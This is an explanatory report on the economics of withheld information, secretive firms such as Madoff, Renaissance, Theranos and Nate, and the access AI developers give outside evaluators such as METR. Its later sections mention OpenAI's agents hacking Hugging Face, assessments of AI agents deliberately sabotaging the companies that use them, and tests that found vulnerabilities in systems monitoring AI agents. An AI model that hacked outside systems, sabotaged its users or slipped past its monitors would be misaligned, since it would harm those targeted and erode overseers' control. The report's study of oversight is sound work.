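| 0.05 | Those below 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | Those below 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

A firm with a quality of 0.55 is slightly better than average. If disclosure costs 0.3, revealing its quality would leave it with 0.25, while outsiders value a silent firm at 0.3, so it stays silent even though it has nothing bad to hide. If disclosure costs 0.05, the firm would keep 0.50 by disclosing and get 0.05 by staying silent, so it discloses.

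Suppose an outsider mainly wants to avoid the worst 5 percent of firms. When disclosure costs 0.3, 60 percent of firms are silent, including all of the worst, so a silent firm has a 5 in 60 chance, or about 8 percent, of being among the worst. When disclosure costs 0.05, only 10 percent are silent and the chance is 50 percent. The likelihood ratio rises from about 1.7 to 19. The worst firms are silent in both cases, but silence is stronger evidence against a firm when disclosure costs less, because fewer better firms are silent.

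Confidential disclosure to an auditor could reduce the risk that competitors learn a developer's methods. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through the secure channels that auditors already use. It acknowledges that developers may still be reluctant to reveal practices that show their internal processes to be inadequate. If confidential disclosure removed most of the competitive risk, this reluctance would explain a larger share of the remaining refusals.

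If outside reviews of AI developers are kept completely secret, the public can't draw any conclusion from a refusal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much to publish about such reviews. One option is to publish nothing, not even that a review took place. This protects proprietary information and may make developers more willing to take part, but the public can't tell which developers accepted a review and which refused. Under another option, the evaluators publish some of their findings after giving the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. The evaluators keep control of the report, and the public at least learns that the review happened.

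The auditor might also leak. If a firm would lose 0.3 from publication and sees a one in six chance that the auditor will leak everything, its expected loss from confidential disclosure is 0.05. If it sees an even chance, the expected loss is 0.15, and every firm below 0.3 stays silent. A developer that distrusts an evaluator's security therefore has an honest reason to refuse, though that reason is weaker if it also turns down a more secure evaluator or an inspection on its own premises.

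Smith mentions that critics often fault Verrecchia's model for assuming that disclosure costs every firm the same amount. The best firms may have the most to lose, since rivals would gain little from seeing an ordinary training method. In some models where the cost varies this way, which Smith credits to Wagenhofer (1990), firms disclose only moderate results, so the best firms can stay silent as well as the worst.

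How much a firm would lose to competitors by disclosing information depends on what the information is. Smith separates news that would help competitors from news that would not. A firm has reason to hide good news that would help competitors, but it gains twice from announcing that it is ahead if the announcement doesn't help them catch up. A training method probably belongs in the first group, but the number of times testers tried each harmful request mostly doesn't, since knowing it would hardly help a rival build a better model. Competition is therefore the most natural explanation when a developer keeps its training method secret. It is a less convincing explanation for withholding the number of attempts, although the developer could have a separate reason to do so if the details would help someone misuse the model.

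Honest firms sometimes refuse to answer narrow questions. Smith cites research by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that company managers on calls with investors sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts of money, places or dates. The researchers attributed this to proprietary concerns. That motive is an inference, but it seems unlikely that all of these managers were running frauds.

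Firms in an industry may also be better off on average if none of them discloses. In the example above, outsiders value firms at 0.5 on average whether or not anyone discloses, because every firm that gains by disclosing lowers outsiders' valuation of the silent ones. When disclosure costs 0.3, 40 percent of firms disclose, and the average firm is left with 0.38 instead of the 0.5 it would have if all firms could commit to silence. Smith adds that the public might still benefit from the disclosures, for instance because competitors learn from them.

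### Firms that do not have the answer

A firm can also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. An outsider might ask a developer how often its model helps users with a particular attack, when the developer has never tested for this. The developer can say so, but may be unable to prove that no test was run.

Smith traces this argument to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose again that firms have qualities between 0 and 1, with free disclosure, but that half of them don't know their own quality. Firms that know they are bad can hide among the ignorant ones, which are average. Informed firms with qualities below about 0.41 stay silent. If only a tenth of firms are ignorant, that threshold falls to about 0.24, because bad firms can hide less easily when outsiders are fairly sure that a firm knows its quality.

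Madoff could not plausibly have said that he had no records to disclose, because a manager who has bought $3 billion of shares has records of where they are. An AI developer can more plausibly say that it has no test results, because it chooses which tests to run. But if the developer is telling the truth and hasn't tested for a serious danger, that is still important for an outsider concerned about safety to know. An auditor can sometimes check the claim by asking for a list of the tests the developer ran, which may be less sensitive than the results.

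Managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for staying quiet. The models assume managers care only about what outsiders think of the firm today. A company that expects to deal with the same regulators and customers for years has more reason to be open, so its silence on a checkable question is a little more surprising.

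### Observers who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling also depends on observers drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, to tell whether senders kept quiet by mistake or because they expected to get away with it.

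The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback.

A sender can gain by hiding a low number if receivers treat silence as no information. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and senders want receivers to guess high. They reveal a 3, 4 or 5 but hide a 1 or 2, so the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who treats silence as no information guesses 3, the average of all five numbers, which is too high by 1.5 on average. A sender with a 2 therefore does better by hiding it. If receivers always guessed 1 after a silence, that sender would reveal the 2.

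The same mistake makes silence less informative about firms, because honest firms have little reason to disclose their methods if outsiders don't mind silence. In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.05, only firms below 0.1 stayed silent, because outsiders valued silent firms at 0.05. If trusting outsiders valued them at 0.4 instead, any firm below 0.45 would stay silent. The silent firms would average about 0.23, so outsiders would be overvaluing them. Even a sceptic who understood this would learn less from a firm's silence, since the chance that a silent firm was among the worst 5 percent would fall from 50 percent to 11 percent.

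The role of feedback in the experiment matters here because investors and AI users rarely find out what a company withheld. Madoff's clients did get regular feedback, but it came from false account statements that made their trust seem justified.

People may also be less suspicious when suspicion is unpleasant. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran similar games in which the hidden information sometimes reflected on the receivers. Compared with games on a neutral subject, receivers were significantly less sceptical of the sender's messages when a sceptical reading threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it flattered them. An investor who had recommended Madoff to friends would have had a similar reason not to suspect him, though the experiment didn't involve money managers.

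Partial disclosure can mislead people as well. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders who could disclose two attributes revealed more unfavourable information than senders who could disclose only one. They expected receivers to become especially suspicious if they disclosed one attribute and withheld the other, but the receivers did not become more suspicious. A developer that publishes its model's coding scores but not its safety results might escape suspicion in the same way.

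Even a company that publishes a great deal can choose what to show. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) tested such selection in the laboratory and found that it often distorted communication more than concealment did. Some receivers partly overlooked that the sender had chosen the evidence. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes only the best score. The published score will average about 83, although the tests average 50. An outsider who knew there had been five tests could allow for this, but the developer can leave out the other four.

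## Secretive firms that were frauds and secretive firms that were not

Finance researchers have tested several warning signs against real cases of fraud by investment managers. Some, such as past violations and odd patterns in reported returns, predicted trouble better than chance. None of the three main studies was designed to test whether managers who refuse to explain their strategies are more likely to be frauds. The evidence on secrecy comes mostly from the histories of individual firms.

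### Signs that predicted trouble

In *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, Dimmock and Gerken (2012) estimated each investment advisory firm's risk of fraud from the disclosures it had to file with the SEC from 2001 to 2006. The main form, Form ADV, covers a firm's past legal and regulatory violations, its conflicts of interest and the monitoring it is subject to. An investor who avoided the riskiest 5 percent of firms would have avoided 29 percent of the fraud cases and more than 40 percent of the money lost.

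A model like this can fit the cases it was built on but fail on new ones. Farizo (2020), in *Essays on Financial Institutions and Advisors*, tested for this with Dimmock and Gerken. They collected 981 frauds from SEC cases between 2001 and 2016, but tested their predictions only on registered advisers, who accounted for 639 of them. The original model still had some power to predict frauds that came to light after the 2012 article, though less than before. When they fitted a new model to the longer period, the riskiest 5 percent of firms accounted for 27.1 percent of the cases.

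That still leaves many false alarms. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 firms are frauds. The new model would flag about five frauds and 45 honest firms, and it would miss the other 15 frauds. A flagged firm would have about an 11 percent chance of being a fraud.

Fraud was more common at firms with past violations, even minor ones, and at firms that traded securities with their own clients. It was also more common at firms whose clients were mostly agents investing for someone else, as Madoff's feeder funds were. It was less common at firms with a dedicated compliance chief or large clients.

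The model would have been little use against Madoff for most of his career because he filed no form for his investment business until he registered it in 2006. It also could not cover the 342 frauds that unregistered advisers committed. The model was worse at predicting frauds that senior executives ran or knew about, like Madoff's, than frauds by junior employees acting alone. The riskiest 5 percent of firms accounted for 61.8 percent of the cases involving junior employees acting alone.

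Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, looked for signs of fraud in the returns that funds reported. Someone who makes up returns may be reluctant to report losses, or may repeat the same figure too often. Bollen and Pool checked for such patterns in 195 "problem" funds, which had faced SEC enforcement actions or investor lawsuits, and in 8,575 others, according to Vanderbilt University's *How to Catch a Hedge Fund Cheater* (2011). Madoff's record shows only seven losing months, all small, in nearly 15 years, which makes it an obvious candidate for the test for too few losses.

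Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* reports that one of the tests, which picked out returns that looked random, flagged 51 percent of the funds charged with reporting violations and 23 percent of the non-problem funds. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, but 23 percent of the 8,575 non-problem funds is about 1,970 funds. Even if all 195 problem funds had been charged with reporting violations, the test would have caught only about 100, or one for every 20 false alarms. Some of those alarms may not have been false, since Bollen thinks some of the flagged funds could be frauds that nobody has charged yet. But a lawsuit doesn't prove that a problem fund was a fraud.

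*Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) examined 444 reports from a company that investigates hedge funds for prospective investors, typically for $12,500 a report. The company's investigators interviewed managers, ran background checks and compared the managers' statements with outside records. They found misrepresentations about past legal or regulatory problems in 21 percent of cases, and in 28 percent they found statements on other subjects that were wrong or impossible to verify.

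Funds were more likely to have had legal or regulatory problems if their managers misrepresented facts, if the funds priced their own holdings or if they did not use one of the four largest accounting firms. A risk score based on the reports also predicted which funds would later fail. In the published version, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2012) again linked weaknesses in how funds were run to later poor performance and closure.

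A fund can fail without being a fraud, however. Treating every discrepancy as a sign of fraud would have produced many false alarms, because 42 percent of the funds had a misrepresentation or an inconsistency, and most of those funds were presumably not frauds. The funds were also not a random sample, since investors tended to order a report about three months after a fund's performance had peaked, and a history of legal trouble could be a reason to order one.

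Brown and colleagues suggest that limited transparency may help explain why Madoff's scheme lasted so long. They also note that funds with proprietary trading models typically disclose less about how they invest, but they do not treat those funds as likely frauds. Most auditors refused to discuss their audits with the investigators, and some would not even confirm that a fund was their client, whether or not the fund had given permission. The biggest accounting firms were especially reluctant, so an investor who took every refusal as a sign of fraud would have suspected the funds with the best-known auditors.

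There is better evidence that inspection makes managers report more honestly. Farizo describes 2009 research by Bollen and Pool, which found that hedge funds were nearly twice as likely to report a small gain as a small loss. The imbalance disappeared in months when the funds were being audited. In a 2016 study, Dimmock and Gerken found that misreporting fell after the SEC made more hedge funds register, then rose again after a court struck down the requirement. Registered funds had to follow record-keeping rules and accept SEC oversight, but they did not have to publish their trading strategies.

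### A secretive fund with real profits

Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, is the usual example of a secretive investment firm that is not a fraud. Its Medallion fund trades by computer, using statistical patterns in market prices. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman, in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), put Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after them. Those returns are far harder to believe than the ones Madoff reported, so an investor who avoided the less believable returns would have avoided Medallion rather than Madoff.

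Renaissance keeps its trading rules and software secret from competitors, the public and the clients of its other funds. Its employees sign non-disclosure agreements, and in 2003 it sued two researchers who had left for a rival, accusing them of taking trade secrets. Inside the firm, though, researchers can generally see one another's work, and many have their own money in Medallion. The fund bought out its last outside investors in 2005, apart from a few people with ties to the firm.

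Outsiders can't audit Medallion, but they can find out who is in a position to check it. Renaissance is a registered adviser, so its Form ADV must name the auditors, brokers and custodians of its private funds. The firm also publishes a quarterly list of its American shareholdings, although the list combines all its funds and doesn't show when they traded.

A tax dispute provided stronger evidence that Medallion's profits were real. For more than a decade, Medallion did much of its trading through accounts owned by Deutsche Bank and Barclays, and it collected the profits under option contracts with the two banks. A US Senate subcommittee examined the arrangement in 2014 and put the profits at about $34 billion. The banks had their own records of the trades and had to pay out the profits, and they were unlikely to pay for imaginary trades. Tax payments alone would be much weaker evidence,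 because many of Madoff's clients paid tax on profits that he had invented.

The dispute ended in 2021, when Renaissance insiders agreed to pay as much as $7 billion. It was over how to tax Renaissance's gains, not whether they existed.

The emails about Madoff's options that SEC examiners found in 2004 came from Renaissance, which had invested with him indirectly and reduced its stake. Renaissance kept its own method secret, but its staff still checked whether the options market was large enough for his.

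Medallion can be so secretive partly because hardly anyone outside the firm has to rely on its results. When a company sells shares to investors or medical tests to patients, those buyers do have to rely on what it tells them.

### Theranos

Theranos was a Californian blood-testing company founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003. It said its own analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and it raised more than $700 million. The SEC alleged that the device could perform only a limited number of tests and that Theranos ran most samples on modified commercial machines, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of fraud cases against technology companies. Holmes and the company settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations. In January 2022, a jury in a separate criminal case convicted her of defrauding investors, and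 a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

Theranos cited trade secrecy as its reason for not opening its technology to scientific scrutiny. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, pointed out in early 2015 that the business press had covered the company widely but peer-reviewed journals contained nothing about its technology. Theranos also withheld information from Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that hosted its testing centres. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, testified at her trial that the company had not told Walgreens it was using modified machines because the modifications were a trade secret.

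The modifications may well have been valuable to a competitor, and were arguably a trade secret. But Theranos could have told Walgreens that it was using other companies' machines without explaining how it had altered them. As a business partner, Walgreens needed to know that Theranos's own device wasn't running most of the tests.

Outsiders could also test the results without seeing inside the device. In 2015 a team led by Brian Kidd had 60 healthy adults tested by Theranos and by two established laboratories. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two. The difference was a reason to look further, though not proof of fraud, since results vary between laboratories. Federal inspectors, who had the right to enter the laboratory, found serious deficiencies in late 2015, and the government revoked the California laboratory's certificate the next year.

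### Nate

Nate was a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. When a customer chose a product and tapped "buy", the software was meant to select the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. According to a 2022 report by the technology news site The Information, quoted by Gizmodo, this was hard to automate because the software had to find the right buttons on each site without getting blocked.

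In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI processed the orders, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were processing them by hand. In June 2021 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate later used simple bots for some orders, but the SEC says these were much less advanced than the AI he had described. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel reported in June 2026 that both cases were still at an early stage, with a conference in the criminal case set for November.

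Trade secrecy plays only a small part in the charges. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a summary of the indictment by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. He allegedly gave false explanations for this, including that the data was a "trade secret". The summary says that he hid the rate from investors and most employees, but doesn't specify which of them heard that explanation. The SEC's complaint doesn't mention trade secrets, although it alleges that he told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other staff.

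Most of the alleged deception was lying, not refusing to answer. In February 2020, an investor's employee asked how often a human had to intervene. According to the complaint, Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent on the sites Nate's customers used most. The same employee had tried the app and seen a purchase apparently succeed. Nate's engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. They also had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete those investors' later orders.

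An investor who tried the app had something like black-box access to an AI model. The investor could place an order and see the result, but not whether software or a person had processed it. Orders from an unfamiliar email address might have been more revealing, because Nate's workers would not have known to hurry, and Saniger had told another investor that the average order took only 10 seconds. The dashboard would have been better still, and it would not have shown a rival how to build the software. An honest start-up might want to hide a poor automation rate from competitors, but it could show the figure to a prospective investor in confidence.

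Other American cases over false AI claims, often called AI washing, have also been about what companies said. In March 2024 the SEC settled with Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers it accused of advertising AI abilities they didn't have. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also accused the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising-technology company, of fabricating results for software meant to detect fake ad views. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. No company in these cases was punished simply for keeping its methods secret.

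### What each firm withheld

| Firm | What it withheld | From whom | Who could check the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | Individual trades and the firm's records | Clients and their accountants; he also lied to the SEC | DTC, which recorded the firm's shareholdings |
| Renaissance (Medallion) | Trading rules and software | Competitors, the public and clients of its other funds | Banks, brokers, auditors and regulators |
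| Theranos | The limits of its device and its use of commercial machines | Investors, Walgreens and scientists | Other laboratories and federal inspectors |
| Nate (as alleged) | The share of orders completed automatically | Investors and most employees | Anyone with access to the dashboard or order records |

All four firms claimed a valuable secret, so the claim alone would not have helped an investor tell them apart. Renaissance hid how it made money, but banks and brokers had records showing that it did. Madoff hid whether he was trading at all. Theranos hid how little its device could do, and Nate allegedly hid that its AI wasn't completing purchases. In the last three cases, someone could have checked the basic claim without learning anything an honest firm would need to keep from its competitors.

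The firms also differed in what their own employees knew. Renaissance's researchers could see the system that made the money, while most of Nate's employees allegedly could not see whether its AI worked. But many honest firms restrict information internally to prevent leaks, and four firms are far too few to show that internal secrecy is a reliable sign of fraud.

### Why famous cases cannot give a base rate

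Three of these four firms stand accused or convicted of fraud, but such a small and unusual sample can't show how common fraud is among secretive firms. Madoff, Theranos and Nate are well known because of scandals, and Medallion because of its extraordinary profits. Few people write books about secretive firms that do roughly what they say.

Suppose, as before, that there are 606 secretive firms and 18 of them are frauds. If journalists write about all 18 frauds and the six most successful honest firms, then frauds make up 75 percent of the secretive firms the public has heard of, but only about 3 percent of all secretive firms.

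Large studies reduce this problem by including thousands of firms that were never involved in a scandal, but they still depend on which frauds have come to light. A list of apparently honest firms compiled in 2007 would have included Madoff's. Any such list is likely to include some undiscovered frauds, because the median fraud in Farizo's data lasted three years and a few lasted more than a decade.

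Counting only the frauds that were caught can bias the results in either direction. If regulators look harder at firms with past violations, they will catch more of the frauds at those firms, and past violations will seem a stronger sign of fraud than they are. If secrecy helps frauds avoid detection, secretive frauds will be missing from the data, and secrecy will seem a weaker sign of fraud than it is. A reliable estimate would require making the same request of a random sample of firms, recording which ones refused, and inspecting every firm in the sample. Probably only a regulator with legal powers could inspect the firms that refused.

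## What AI developers have shown outside evaluators and what they have withheld

Several leading AI developers have let outside evaluators examine their models and internal records, but on limited terms. A developer can limit the scope of an evaluator's work, for instance to one model or one incident. It can also show an evaluator a great deal and then limit what the evaluator publishes, so that at least one outsider has seen the evidence and the public has to decide how far to trust that outsider. If a developer refuses access altogether, nobody outside the company can check its claims.

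### What METR has seen

Much of the public record concerns METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. The terms have varied a lot, as four of its engagements show.

| Engagement | People and time | What METR could see | Control over publication |
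|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | METR reviewers | Drafts with and without redactions, plus further evidence in writing and in conversation | Anthropic chose what its own public report left out; METR published a separate review |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | METR staff, 16 February to 16 March | Internal models and non-public evidence at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence appeared |
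| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Three researchers, six days | Material within an agreed scope | OpenAI could redact |
| Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR checked Anthropic's existing argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible sabotage risk, meaning a risk that they would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. But METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence, and it acknowledged that its methods would not have been reliable against a developer that tried to game the review.

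METR itself chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The evaluators asked whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that use them, and whether they might try. The four companies let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR then wrote each company a private report. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could put in the public report but had no editorial control over the report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

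METR went to OpenAI in August 2026 because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. An investigation with that scope can explain what the agents did but leave open whether managers had ignored earlier warnings. It was also small. Three people worked for six days, or 18 person-days, compared with nearly 140 person-days at Anthropic that autumn, where 2.5 people worked for eleven weeks.

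The longer assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was there from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. The team saw data on computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". The access included test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

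METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It probably had to take some of the scores on trust, since it could not freely rerun the tests.

Companies have also let outsiders look for vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor their AI agents. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes two such tests from 2026, each lasting three weeks. One METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring. Another tested OpenAI's, together with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found new vulnerabilities and METR published reports on them, so the companies had granted access that could embarrass them.

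### What a redaction statement covers

In a redaction statement, an evaluator publicly reports whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR stated that, except where the Frontier Risk Report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

METR had also removed material from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 model. Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions in an online comment: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a report like this one, which METR had not intended as robust oversight.

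*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR shared its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept confidential.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence came from an index that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on this index, but other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4.

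A reader with only this evidence could reasonably suspect that the true figure was well below two. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

The redactions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion, which alarmed people who worry about losing control of AI. But rapid progress may also please investors, so this doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a finding that only made it look bad. Better evidence comes from May 2026, when METR (2026) published a review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised its use of a staff survey in particular.

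The same review shows that redaction statements can fail to cover unpublished evidence. METR noted in an updated version that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. In its March review of an Anthropic report on another model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had discussed what the company removed from the public version.

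A redaction statement also can't cover documents that the evaluator never saw. If a developer has 100 relevant documents, shows an evaluator 80 and later redacts the contents of five, readers will learn from the statement about the five but not about the 20 that the evaluator never received.

### The private and public versions of Anthropic's August report

Readers rarely find out what a company left out of a public report. They learned some of what Anthropic left out of its August 2026 risk report because METR had read a private version.

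Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One section deals with the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

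*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares the wording of the public and private reports. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

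METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work achieves what used to take just 11 days less than two years. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. METR's own later assessment gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

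The public sentence was a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt. Competition doesn't explain this omission well. A rival might learn something from the underlying figures, but it would gain little from knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether it was above or below two. Anthropic may have preferred a short answer, or it may have wanted to avoid the attention that comes with crossing a threshold. The wording alone can't show which.

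However, Anthropic gave METR the version that exposed the difference. It also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it presumably agreed to let METR disclose the difference. This suggests that Anthropic was not determined to hide its doubts.

Anthropic also chose to disclose in the August report that, for about eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on some 133 million chats with contractors. It also raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low that misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would cause catastrophic harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to, but on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

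### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies were inviting evaluators to work in their offices, and a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for these arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

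On 13 October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer would take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two developers at the same time.

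*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

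The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources and describes bargaining positions that were changing within days. But Anthropic's answer confirms part of it, since a right to approve reports is a form of editorial control, even if it applies only to new evaluators. These evaluators also have the greatest need to show the public that they are independent.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff received company computers and workspace, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is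 funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, which it pays.

A developer can give up its veto over an evaluator's conclusions and still control the evidence. Anthropic did not change the conclusions of the assessment that METR published three weeks later, but it removed most of the best evidence for them.

Another person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that these arguments are hard to settle because the facts a developer considers most valuable can be the same ones an outsider needs to judge the risk. For example, Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. To check this, a reader would need to know how much computing power Anthropic used and when, which is the kind of information Anthropic says it can't publish.

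### Refusals, and how to read them

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models before release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the American government would review such models in future.

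A White House request probably explains much of Anthropic's decision, although the published accounts don't establish that it was the only reason. In the month of the decision, the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British testers until American officials had checked them, as Stan (2026) reported in October in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Although the decision looked like an attempt to avoid inspection, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" the same day to the group that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, apparently METR.

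On 12 October, the British government announced that its institute would keep its early access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models but would not promise permanent access, because Britain relied on another country's technology. The September refusal was at least partly a decision by the White House, so an outsider could not safely infer from it that Anthropic had something to hide.

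Anthropic refused more plainly in December, after a House of Commons committee wrote to ask about the redactions in METR's November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The letter did not offer the committee a confidential reading.

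METR's staff had seen the redacted material, so for METR the redactions only limited what could be published. The committee was in effect refused access to it.

Developers that admit no outside evaluator are harder to identify, because no public list of them seems to exist. METR does not name Microsoft or xAI among its past partners, but both companies, along with Google, have agreed to let the US government review models before release. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from METR's list, but METR may never have asked them, or other evaluators may have examined their models. Both companies have released the weights of many models, so anyone can inspect those models without permission, but not the companies' training records.

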